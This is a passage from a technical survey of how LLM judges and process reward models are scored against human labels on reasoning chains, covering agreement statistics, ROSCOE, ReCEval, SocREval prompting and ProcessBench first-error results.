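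Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for ordinary F1. However, they drew each judge's rates at random between 0 and 1, which makes half the judges worse than guessing. The advantage could differ among judges that a researcher would seriously consider.

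Calculating TPR and TNR means treating the human labels as correct, and errors in those labels distort the rate for the rarer label most. If humans called 10 of 100 steps wrong, but 3 of those 10 were actually correct, a flawless judge would have a raw agreement of 97% but a TNR of 70%.

### Why guessing scores lower in the first-error task

A judge that tosses a coin for each step gets a TPR, TNR and balanced F1 of about 50%. Guessing scores much lower in the first-error task, where the judge must name the same step as the humans. A nine-step solution has ten possible answers, including "no error", so a judge that picks one at random is right 10% of the time, whether or not the solution contains an error.

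A guesser can do slightly better by choosing how often to answer "no error". If a solution has nine steps and errors are equally likely in each, the best strategy is to answer "no error" a quarter of the time. This gives a TPR of 25%, a TNR of 75% / 9 = 8.3%, and a balanced F1 of 12.5%. For a solution with n steps, the highest balanced F1 such a guesser can expect is 2 / (1 + √n)², which is about 19% for the five-step solutions typical of ProcessBench's grade-school problems. Real errors are more common in early steps, so a guesser who knew this could score higher, but still well below 50%.

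Pandit and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as the level of random guessing for this task too, so they describe a PRM with a balanced F1 of 37% as significantly worse than guessing. But Hard2Verify solutions have about nine steps each, so the PRM did roughly three times as well as blind guessing would.

A judge that always answers "no error" has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50% even though it detects no errors. Llama-3.3-70B came close to this behavior on Hard2Verify, with a balanced accuracy of 49% but a balanced F1 of only 2.5%.

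The first-error task is also stricter for judges that don't guess. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of flawed ones, but names the right step in only three quarters of the flawed solutions it rejects. Requiring the right step lowers its TNR from 80% to 60% and its balanced F1 from 85% to 72%. In Pandit and colleagues' results, GPT-5's step labels gave a balanced F1 of 89.5% when scored on whether each solution was entirely correct, but 75.7% when scored on where its first error was.

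### Graded scores

Some judges give a grade instead of a yes or no. Suppose that humans have graded five proofs from 0 to 7, and that Judges P and Q grade them too:

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | Proof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge P | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Judge Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Somers' D measures whether a judge puts items in the same order as the humans. It builds on Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of items. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same item higher, and discordant if they put different items higher. If either rater gives the two items the same grade, the pair is neither. τ is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. With X for the human grades and Y for the judge's:

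D(Y|X) = τ(X,Y) / τ(X,X)

The denominator, τ(X,X), compares the human grades with themselves, so it is the share of pairs in which the humans gave the two proofs different grades. The humans gave proofs 1, 2 and 3 the same grade, which ties three of the ten pairs, so τ(X,X) = 7 / 10 = 0.7. Judge P orders five of the other seven pairs as the humans do, reverses proofs 3 and 4, and gives proofs 3 and 5 the same grade. Hence τ(X,Y) = (5 − 1) / 10 = 0.4, and Somers' D is 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57. The order of the variables matters, because with the judge's grades as X the result would be 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44.

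Golovneva and colleagues preferred Somers' D to Kendall's τ because ties in the human labels lower the maximum possible τ. Judge Q correctly orders all seven pairs that the humans separated, but its τ is 7 / 10 = 0.7. Somers' D divides τ by τ(X,X), which raises Judge Q's score to 1. It therefore penalises a judge for tying items that the humans separated, but not for separating items that the humans tied. When both raters give only yes or no, Somers' D equals TPR + TNR − 1, which is Youden's J.

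Spearman's correlation also measures order. It replaces each rater's grades with ranks, gives tied items the average of the ranks they share, and calculates the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result is 0.52 for Judge P and 1 for Judge Q. When there are many items and few grades, many items tie. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that these ties make a rank correlation hard to interpret, and that people who grade from 1 to 5 aren't trying to rank the items against each other.

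Judge Q grades every proof one point too high, but this doesn't affect Somers' D or Spearman's correlation. If the pass mark were 3, Judge Q would pass all five proofs, while the humans would pass two.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does take the size of disagreements into account. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, give the formula:

QWK = 1 − Σ w(i,j) O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) E(i,j)

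Here O(i,j) is how often the humans give grade i and the judge gives grade j, and E(i,j) is how often this would happen by chance. The weight w(i,j) is (i − j)² divided by a constant, so a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The constant cancels out, so QWK equals 1 − A/B, where A is the average squared difference between the paired grades and B is the average squared difference when every human grade is paired with every grade from the judge. For Judge P, A is 1.4 and B is 3.0, so QWK is 0.53. For Judge Q, A is 1 and B is 4.2, so QWK is 0.76.

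Like ordinary kappa, QWK depends on how the grades are distributed. If the humans had graded the proofs 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and Judge Q had again graded each one a point too high, its QWK would have been 0.32 instead of 0.76.

The simplest statistics use the units of the grading scale. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the judge's grade and the human one. Bias is the average of the judge's grade minus the human grade, so a positive bias means the judge is too generous. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference, which gives large differences more weight. Researchers also report how often the grades match exactly or differ by at most one point.

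| Statistic | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Somers' D | 0.57 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.52 | 1 |
| QWK | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Exact match | 20% | 0% |
| Within one point | 80% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RMSE | 1.18 | 1.0 |
| Bias | −0.2 | +1.0 |

Judge P's bias is small only because its generous grade for proof 3 offsets its harsh ones. Both judges are off by one point on average, but Judge Q's error is much easier to fix, because subtracting one from every grade would make its grades match the human grades exactly.

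### Comparing the judge with a second human

None of these statistics has a threshold for good agreement that applies to every task. Because a judge usually stands in for a human, the natural comparison is the agreement between two humans who grade the same items independently. In Ospanov and colleagues' set of 48 flawed olympiad solutions, two expert graders gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, with a QWK of 0.76. A judge that gave the same grade as one of these experts 58% of the time would match that expert as often as the other expert did, even though 58% might look low on its own.

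It is safer to make this comparison with several statistics, because Judge Q never gives the right grade and its QWK is also 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues also had experts grade some solutions with errors inserted by a model. Those experts gave the same grade less often, 51% of the time, but their grades never differed by more than one point. The team takes its minimum QWK for judges, 0.70, from automated scoring in education, and notes that the right minimum varies between fields.

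A judge can have a higher agreement rate than humans without being more accurate if researchers compare humans with each other but compare the judge with a consensus. Suppose again that all raters, including the judge, are right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, so that any two of them agree on 82% of yes/no items. The majority of three humans is right 97.2% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on about 88% of items. The judge appears six points better than a human, although it is equally accurate. A fair test would compare a fourth human with the same majority, and that human would also agree with it on about 88% of items.

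Elangovan and colleagues found this effect in real data. They used a dataset in which five people had decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is similar to checking a reasoning step. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and works with any number of raters. Agreement was 0.70 among the humans and 0.72 between Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) and the human majority. The judge seemed as good as the humans overall because of the disputed items. On the most disputed 16%, agreement was 0.04 among the humans and 0.37 between the judge and the human majority. On the 58% where all five people had agreed, the figures were 1.00 and 0.83.

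The 1.00 is true by definition, because the team selected only items on which all five annotators agreed. The 0.83 is more informative, because it means the judge contradicted all five annotators on 11% of the clearest items. These probably weren't random errors, since the judge's alpha with itself across repeated runs was 0.96. Kappa and alpha correct for chance agreement, but they don't reveal a mistake that a judge makes every time.

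The same caution applies to ProcessBench, where each label comes from three experts who agreed. Three people agree less often than two, so the share of solutions on which the first three experts all agreed is not an upper limit for judges. With the 90% accuracy assumed above, all three would agree on only 73% of yes/no items.

### Figures from different studies

The same judge can get very different agreement figures on the same data, depending on the measure used. *SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores from 1 to 5 with human scores on four of the ROSCOE datasets. On average, Somers' D was 0.40, Kendall's τ was 0.49 and Spearman's correlation was 0.55. The scores matched exactly 48% of the time, and the mean absolute error was 0.91. A judge with a Spearman correlation of 0.55 in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than one with a Somers' D of 0.40 in another.

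Even two values of Somers' D may not be comparable. In their main comparison, Golovneva and colleagues set X to whether the humans had found a particular kind of error, whereas He and colleagues set it to the humans' overall quality score. A judge could be good at grading overall quality but poor at noticing repeated steps, for example.

For yes/no labels, TPR, TNR and the share of correct items are enough to calculate every other statistic in the table for Judges A and B. Raw agreement alone is not enough to calculate TPR and TNR, but balanced accuracy (m) and balanced F1 (f) are enough if a paper reports both. The two rates are m + √(m² − mf) and m − √(m² − mf). The formula doesn't determine which rate is the TPR, but for a judge known to be lenient, it is the higher one.

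## Scoring whole explanations: GPT-4 against fine-tuned metrics

Early automatic metrics for reasoning chains used small language models to compare pieces of text, instead of prompting a large model to judge the reasoning. In 2023, He and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two well-known sets of these metrics, ROSCOE (2022) and ReCEval (2023). With a carefully written prompt, GPT-4's scores matched human quality scores much better than either set did. Its lead was largest on grade-school arithmetic, where a judge can do well just by working out the answer.

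### How ROSCOE scores a chain

ROSCOE, by Golovneva and colleagues, has 18 metrics that each score a chain from 0 to 1. Eleven need only the chain and its source text, meaning the question and any accompanying passage. The other seven also need a reference solution.

Thirteen of the metrics rely on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A metric called Faithfulness-Step uses these cosines to measure how closely a chain sticks to its source:

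1. Embed each source sentence and each step.
2. For each step, find the highest cosine with any source sentence.
3. Add 1 and divide by 2, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
4. Average the results over all the steps.

If a chain has two steps with highest cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.8, and the chain scores their average, 0.85. Info-Step adds the same comparison in the other direction, so the score also drops when part of the source has no similar step. Repetition-Step compares the steps with each other and gives a score near 0 if any two are almost identical.

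Two metrics measure contradiction, using a model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Self-Consistency is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction between any two steps. Source-Consistency is calculated the same way, but between each step and each source sentence. A single contradictory pair is therefore enough to give the whole chain a low score.

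The last three metrics measure fluency. Two use the small language model GPT-2 Large to calculate how predictable the wording is, and one uses a grammar classifier.

None of this checks whether the reasoning is right, and Golovneva and colleagues give examples where this matters. One chain copied most of a passage about Peter the Great's campaign against Azov, which did little to answer the question, but it got 0.97 on Info-Step because it resembled the passage. A correct solution about potted plants got 0.001 on Repetition-Step because its steps had similar wording. Another chain argued that people standing in line for beer and curry are "not just standing in line", and concluded that they are not standing in line. It got 0.98 on Source-Consistency despite contradicting the source.

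The scores are also hard to convert into pass-or-fail judgments. Golovneva and colleagues found that a cutoff that separates good chains from bad in one dataset can fail in another. For one metric, the cutoff that detected repeated steps in a science dataset would have flagged almost every chain in a commonsense dataset, including sound ones.

### Fine-tuning helped with planted errors

Golovneva and colleagues also fine-tuned an embedding model, using correct chains from seven datasets and copies in which a program had inserted errors, such as a changed number or a negated step. The training moved the vector for each source text closer to the correct chain's vector and farther from the altered copy's.

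Fine-tuning worked well on the kinds of errors the program planted. For Info-Chain, which compares the whole chain with the whole source, Somers' D for detecting shuffled steps in competition mathematics rose from 0.03 to 0.75. But on solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K, its correlation with human scores for overall quality rose only from 0.04 to 0.10. The model had probably learned to recognise the program's edits more than bad reasoning in general.

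He and colleagues compared GPT-4 with whichever ROSCOE metric did best on each of four datasets, and a different one won each time:

| Dataset | Best metric without a reference solution | Somers' D with human quality scores |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Repetition-Step | 0.32 |
| e-SNLI | Info-Step | 0.30 |
| DROP | Grammar | 0.22 |
| Cosmos QA | Source-Consistency | 0.18 |

All four of these results came from models that had not been trained on reasoning chains, although He and colleagues describe ROSCOE as a method that needs fine-tuning. If the fine-tuned embeddings had been the only option, the best values would have been 0.20, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11, an average of 0.19 instead of 0.26.

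Choosing the best metric for each dataset also makes ROSCOE look better than it would in practice, because someone with a new dataset and no human scores would not know which metric to use. The grammar metric, for example, did best on DROP, but its Somers' D on GSM8K is −0.13, so it tended to rank the worse solutions higher there.

### How ReCEval scores a step

ReCEval rates each step on whether it is correct and whether it is informative. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, it first divides the text into small units by working out who does what to whom in each sentence. It judges correctness with a model that reads two pieces of text together and estimates whether one follows from the other. ROSCOE's embedding metrics instead turn each text into a vector separately and compare the vectors.

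To judge informativeness, ReCEval measures how much easier a step makes it to predict the answer. This needs two trained models. One, g′, predicts the answer a from the question q alone, and the other, g, also sees the text t. Lee and Hockenmaier give the formula as:

CVI(t → a | q) = −log g′(a | q) + log g(a | q, t)

CVI stands for conditional V-information. If g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.2, and g, which also receives the step as input, gives it 0.8, the CVI is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A step that only restates the question leaves the probability unchanged and scores about 0.

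The answer is the one the chain gives, which may be wrong, so a false step can still be informative. Tyrion's second step, which treats a day as two days, makes the answer "12" much easier to predict. ReCEval therefore needs a separate score for correctness.

### Asking GPT-4 for a score

He and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. It scored 756 chains from four of the datasets that Golovneva and colleagues' experts had labelled:

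- GSM8K: 200 solutions to grade-school word problems.
- e-SNLI: 151 explanations of whether one sentence supports another.
- DROP: 210 explanations about passages that require counting, comparing or calculating.
- Cosmos QA: 195 explanations that require common sense about everyday situations.

Versions of GPT-3 wrote all the chains. The GSM8K solutions work towards an answer, while the other chains explain whether a text supports a given claim.

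With the plain prompt, the judge assesses whether the response answers the question "in a well-justified manner" and scores it from 1 (incomprehensible and wrong) to 5 (clear and correct). The prompt also includes one scored example from the same dataset, mainly to show the output format, so the judge is not strictly zero-shot. He and colleagues left zero-shot prompts for later work.

Their improved prompt, SocREval, takes its name from the Socratic method. It adds three instructions:

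- Define the criterion: take both the explanation and the answer into account.
- Analyse first: write an assessment of the response before scoring it.
- Solve first: write your own response to the question before scoring the given one.

The full prompt also changes the example, which now includes a worked solution and a written assessment, so the judge sees these steps demonstrated as well as described in the instructions. The experiment can't separate the effect of the demonstration from that of the instructions.

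Somers' D with the human quality scores came out as follows:

| | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, no reference solution | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| ReCEval | 0.36 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, SocREval | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| ROSCOE, with reference solution | 0.81 | 0.43 | – | – | – |

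If GPT-4 had never given the same score to two chains that the humans scored differently, an average of 0.40 would mean it ordered 70% of such pairs correctly, and 0.58 would mean 79%.

Plain GPT-4 did worse than ROSCOE on e-SNLI. The gap is small for a sample of 151 chains, but it probably arose because the experts often marked explanations down for missing steps, and plain GPT-4's scores had almost no relation to whether a step was missing (Somers' D of −0.04). With SocREval, Somers' D was 0.41.

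A reference solution can also make up for a much weaker model. On GSM8K, ROSCOE's best metric with a reference solution, which detects steps that resemble neither the source nor the reference, reached 0.81, about the same as SocREval. Even ROUGE-L, an old metric that measures how much wording two texts share, reached 0.59 when it compared the chains with human solutions, slightly better than plain GPT-4 did without them.

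### Solving first and analysing first

He and colleagues tested each instruction by adding it to the plain prompt and by removing it from the full one:

| Prompt | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Plain + define | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Plain + analyse first | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Plain + solve first | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
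| Full | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Full − define | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Full − analyse first | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Full − solve first | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

All three instructions help on average, but their effects differ widely between datasets. Solving first matters most for GSM8K, where removing that instruction lowers Somers' D from 0.82 to 0.62, while removing the analysis makes almost no difference. On e-SNLI, adding only the analysis to the plain prompt raises the score from 0.24 to 0.58, the same as the full prompt, and adding only the solution raises it to 0.31.

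This makes sense because a word problem has one correct number, so the judge's own solution works as a reference. In e-SNLI, the answer is usually easy to see and the judge has to decide how well a sentence or two of explanation supports it, so working out the answer again doesn't help much.

Neither instruction helped much on Cosmos QA, and removing "solve first" from the full prompt raised Somers' D slightly. This may be because the judge's own interpretation of an everyday situation is no better than the one it is assessing.

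The wording of the full prompt mattered less. Six versions gave an average Somers' D of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and six choices of example gave the same figures. The full prompt cost about twice as much to run as the plain one because the judge model processes and generates more text.

### What the judge got right and wrong

One GSM8K problem shows how solving first can help. Peter has $42, and each trip to the cinema costs him $7 for a ticket and $7 for popcorn. How many times can he go? The response subtracted $14 from $42 and divided the remaining $28 by 7, which gave four visits. The human score was 2, but plain GPT-4 gave the response 5. When prompted to solve the problem first, GPT-4 divided 42 by 14, got three visits, and gave the response 2.

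The same instructions can also make the judge reject a correct solution. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second half. The response correctly calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second half and a total of 9. The human and plain GPT-4 both rated it 5. When told only to analyse first, GPT-4 wrote that the response had wrongly calculated 5 points when it "should be 5 points", and rated it 2. When told only to solve first, GPT-4 also got a total of 9, but still rated the response 1.

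A judge can give the same score as a human even when its reasoning is wrong. In a problem that He and colleagues present as a success for the full prompt, Blake runs the length of a 100-yard field and back 15 times. Kelly does this once, then runs to the 40-yard line and back 34 times. Blake runs 3,000 yards and Kelly 2,920, so Blake runs 80 yards farther. The response being scored left out the return trips and Kelly's first run, and answered 140. Plain GPT-4 gave it a 5, while the human and SocREval both gave it a 2.

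But SocREval's own answer was 280, because it also left out Kelly's first 200 yards. It then wrote that the response had calculated Kelly's distance correctly, although the response's figure was less than half the true one. Judged by the scores alone, this is a perfect match, but someone who used the written analysis to correct the solution would still get a wrong answer.

The full prompt also sometimes made GPT-4 score responses too high. In a problem about a football team's wins, GPT-4 found the correct answer and explained the response's mistake, but gave the response a 3, while the human and GPT-4 with the plain prompt both gave it a 1.

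### How close the scores are

SocREval gave the same score as the humans 52% of the time, compared with 48% for the plain prompt. The mean absolute error improved more clearly, falling from 0.91 to 0.68 points on the five-point scale.

He and colleagues also converted the scores to yes/no labels for whether a chain deserves a 5. SocREval agreed with the humans on 80% of chains, and the plain prompt agreed on 69%. Somers' D for these labels was 0.51 and 0.37, respectively, which corresponds to balanced accuracies of about 76% and 69%. So even on short GPT-3 chains, SocREval misjudged roughly a quarter when flawless and flawed chains count equally.

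Plain GPT-4 mostly erred by overrating chains. On GSM8K, it mainly overrated chains with wrong answers and scored those with right answers fairly well. The plain prompt makes it give a score immediately, so it can't work through the arithmetic in writing first, and a wrong solution can look as orderly as a right one. SocREval greatly reduced this overrating but did not eliminate it.

### Is it judging the reasoning or the answer?

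SocREval has a much higher Somers' D on GSM8K (0.82) than on Cosmos QA (0.42). Part of the difference may come from checking answers, because human scores on GSM8K depend heavily on whether the answer is right. A judge could therefore get a high Somers' D on GSM8K without assessing the explanation.

In an invented example, humans score 100 chains. The 60 with right answers each get a 5, and of the 40 with wrong answers, 20 get a 2 and 20 get a 1. This gives 2,800 pairs of chains with different human scores. A program that only checks the answer orders 2,400 of these pairs correctly and ties the other 400, so its Somers' D is 2,400 / 2,800 = 0.86. A Somers' D of 0.82 could therefore come mostly from solving the problems and checking the answers.

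The results fit this explanation. Solving the problem first produced most of the gain on GSM8K and little elsewhere. SocREval's scores on GSM8K also tracked missing steps (0.92) more closely than overall quality (0.82). Golovneva and colleagues define a missing step as the absence of something needed to reach the correct answer.

A better test would use only chains with right answers and check whether the judge scores those with flawed reasoning lower. GSM8K may not have enough flawed chains with right answers, since wrong steps were rare in ProcessBench's right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems. Solving the problem first also helps a judge least on these chains. A judge that solved the mask problem would get 12, the same answer as the flawed solution, and might not check the reasoning any further.

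The score on Cosmos QA may be low because GPT-4 is worse at judging common sense, or because people disagree more about what makes a good explanation of an everyday situation. Scores from a second group of experts would help to separate these possibilities.

### Errors that an overall score misses

He and colleagues also checked how well the overall scores tracked particular errors that the experts had marked. The table gives the average Somers' D over the four datasets, with the best ROSCOE metric chosen separately for each error and dataset:

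| Error | ROSCOE, no reference solution | GPT-4, plain prompt | SocREval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Incoherence | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Fact that doesn't match the source | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Redundancy | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Grammar | 0.44 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

ROSCOE's lead on redundancy is convincing. In all four datasets, its best metric for redundancy was one of its two repetition metrics, which measure something closely related. An embedding model can easily compare every pair of steps, while a general question about quality does little to prompt a judge to make those comparisons.

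ROSCOE's lead on hallucination is less convincing. Its best metric for hallucination was a repetition metric on GSM8K and e-SNLI, and the grammar classifier on DROP. Neither checks whether information is invented, so some of these correlations may be due to chance, after many metrics were tried on a small number of errors. On GSM8K, SocREval did better than ROSCOE on hallucination (0.63 against 0.50).

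The comparison is also somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because it was never asked about these errors. The human quality scores were only weakly related to redundancy (0.10) and hallucination (0.04) but more strongly related to missing steps (0.49), probably in part because missing steps were much more common. Even so, a judge that matched the human scores perfectly would have been poor at finding redundant steps.

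### How far the result extends

The datasets were public before GPT-4's release, so it may have seen some of them in training. He and colleagues argue that the large gain from SocREval makes this less of a concern, since a model that already knew the data would have little room to improve. But solving the problem first could let a model recall a memorised answer, so the gain doesn't rule out contamination, especially on GSM8K.

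The experiment also used a stronger model to judge a weaker one's work. He and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 could judge its own chains, which would have required new human labels. That would be a harder test, because a model may make the same mistake when checking a solution as it did when solving the problem. Something like this happened in the race problem, where GPT-4 left out Kelly's first run just as GPT-3 had.

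Newer models would probably gain less from SocREval's instructions, since many of them already work through a problem before they answer. They should also make fewer arithmetic errors like the kind that spoiled the ping-pong verdict. But a higher score on GSM8K would not show that they can find a flaw in a solution that reaches the right answer.

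## Finding the first error: prompted models against trained process reward models

The first-error task allows a direct comparison between prompted judges and process reward models (PRMs), because both can identify a specific step. ProcessBench, released in December 2024, found that the best prompted models beat every PRM it tested. Both kinds of model have improved a lot since then.

### What the training labels measure

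To find the first error with a PRM, a program reports the first step whose probability of being correct falls below a threshold, often 0.5, or "no error" if no step does. These probabilities mean different things depending on where the training labels came from.

Human labels are the most direct source, but trainers still have to interpret them. When Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, they counted its neutral steps, which make no progress, as correct. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead gave each step three labels: one for mathematical errors, one for consistency, and one for whether the step is both error-free and the best way forward. They therefore labeled a neutral step as mathematically correct and consistent, but not as the best way forward.

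Math-Shepherd, a PRM from 2023, gets its labels without human annotators. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right final answer. This needs only an answer key and a lot of computing. But the label measures whether that particular model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. If a model continues eight times from the false second step of the mask solution and seven attempts reach the correct answer, 12, the step gets a success rate of 88%. A correct step in a hard problem can get a low rate because the model makes a mistake later. Zheng and colleagues also point out that labels based on one model's continuations may not suit steps written by another.

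The third source is a prompted judge, which can write labels or filter existing ones. Pala and colleagues did both with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They used it to classify the errors in steps that humans had marked negative, and discarded the steps in which it found no error. For a second dataset, with labels based on continuations, they kept only the steps where the judge's label matched the existing one.

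A judge's label records its opinion. Using a judge to filter existing labels removes some mistakes, but it also removes correct labels that the judge fails to recognise and keeps any mistakes that the judge shares with the original source of the labels. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that training feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

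Some PRMs use no step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls them implicit PRMs because they infer step rewards from weaker signals, such as whether the final answer is right. They seem to locate errors poorly. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on inferred labels got a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and the paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for that test.

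### The first ProcessBench results

Zheng and colleagues gave each prompted judge the problem and the numbered paragraphs of a solution, and asked it for the index of the first wrong paragraph. The main score is balanced F1 averaged over the four subsets, so the 400 grade-school solutions count as much as each set of 1,000 harder ones. The table also gives the two rates underlying F1 on OlympiadBench.

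| Evaluator | Type | Average balanced F1 | Correct solutions accepted (OlympiadBench) | Errors located (OlympiadBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM, continuation labels | 31.5 | 71.1% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 56.5 | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted | 5.1 | 1.5% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Prompted | 6.7 | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prompted | 19.9 | 91.7% | 7.7% |
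| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 32.6 | 33.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Prompted | 45.5 | 97.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted | 61.2 | 92.6% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 61.9 | 58.4% | 45.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted | 71.5 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 87.9 | 95.6% | 80.2% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that existing PRMs typically do worse than the best prompted models. This is true of the table as a whole, but it depends heavily on model size. Their own PRM started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scored 19.9 when prompted and 56.5 after training on PRM800K. This is the cleanest comparison available because both evaluators come from the same model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored only 32.6. In 2024, training was clearly better than prompting for anyone limited to a model of this size.

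Of the two weakest judges in the table, Llama-3.1-8B flags an error in almost every solution and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in almost none. Llama still located 32.4% of the errors on OlympiadBench, more than random guessing would on solutions of about nine steps. It can apparently recognise some bad steps but not a sound solution.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) provides more evidence that small judges do some real checking. It tested how often Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B could find the first wrong step in ProcessBench solutions, using only flawed solutions, 200 from each subset it used. Guessing from a step's position alone could be right at most 19.3% of the time on GSM8K and 22.5% on Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-7B was right 52.0% and 33.0% of the time, and Mistral-Small-24B 48.5% and 32.0%. Much of Qwen2.5-7B's trouble in the full task comes from rejecting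 correct solutions, since it accepted only a third of them even on GSM8K.

A model that is good at mathematics isn't necessarily good at judging reasoning steps. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model specialised for mathematics, scored well below the general Qwen2.5-72B because it missed most errors.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B have nearly the same average but suit different jobs. At the rates in the table, if 90 of 100 olympiad solutions were correct, GPT-4o would raise about 37 false alarms and locate about five of the ten errors. Qwen2.5-72B would raise about seven and locate about four. Few people would accept 30 extra false alarms to locate one more error, but GPT-4o's higher catch rate would matter more if most of the solutions were wrong.

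### Votes, thresholds and later steps

The open-weight judges had an advantage over GPT-4o and o1-mini because each wrote eight critiques of every solution, and Zheng and colleagues used the most common answer. GPT-4o wrote one critique per solution using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and o1-mini wrote one sampled critique.

Zheng and colleagues also ran the open-weight judges with greedy decoding. Averaging those results over the four subsets gives QwQ-32B-Preview a score of 49.1, well below GPT-4o, instead of the 71.5 it reached with voting. Qwen2.5-72B drops only from 61.2 to 58.5, and Qwen2.5-7B rises from 32.6 to 36.8. Voting helps when a judge's mistakes vary between attempts, but it can reinforce a tendency that most attempts share. On GSM8K, voting cut the share of correct solutions that Qwen2.5-7B accepted from 66.3% to 33.2%.

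QwQ's large drop may be partly due to many critiques never reaching a usable answer, rather than to weaker judgment alone. On OlympiadBench, greedy decoding lowered both its acceptance rate, from 54.6% to 31.9%, and its catch rate, from 61.4% to 37.8%. A stricter judge would accept fewer correct solutions but usually catch more errors. A single sampled critique would have been a fairer comparison with o1-mini.

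A PRM's benchmark score can depend on the threshold used to label steps correct or incorrect. In the original ProcessBench comparison, this affected only Skywork's two PRMs, because the others output a correct/incorrect prediction directly. Zheng and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on GSM8K. Choosing the best threshold for each subset afterwards would have raised the larger Skywork model's average only from 42.1 to 43.9, so the threshold doesn't explain its poor score. Later papers choose thresholds differently, which makes small differences between papers hard to interpret. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), for example, tunes the thresholds of some PRMs on the MATH subset.

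Another difference is that a prompted judge in ProcessBench sees the complete solution, while a standard PRM scores each step from the problem and the text up to that point. Later steps can help in judging earlier ones, since they may justify a step that looked odd or reach an impossible result that exposes a wrong value.

In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much seeing later steps matters for their own PRM. Without later steps, it located the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7%. The team attributes much of the improvement to detours that look like mistakes until the solver uses them. Some of the early gap between PRMs and prompted judges may therefore have come from how much text each could see.

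### Better-trained verifiers

Process reward models (PRMs) improved quickly after 2024, partly because developers used prompted judges to produce better training labels and partly because newer PRMs write out an analysis before giving a verdict.

| Trained evaluator | How it differs | Average balanced F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B-PRM800K | Human labels, with error types from a judge | 65.2 |
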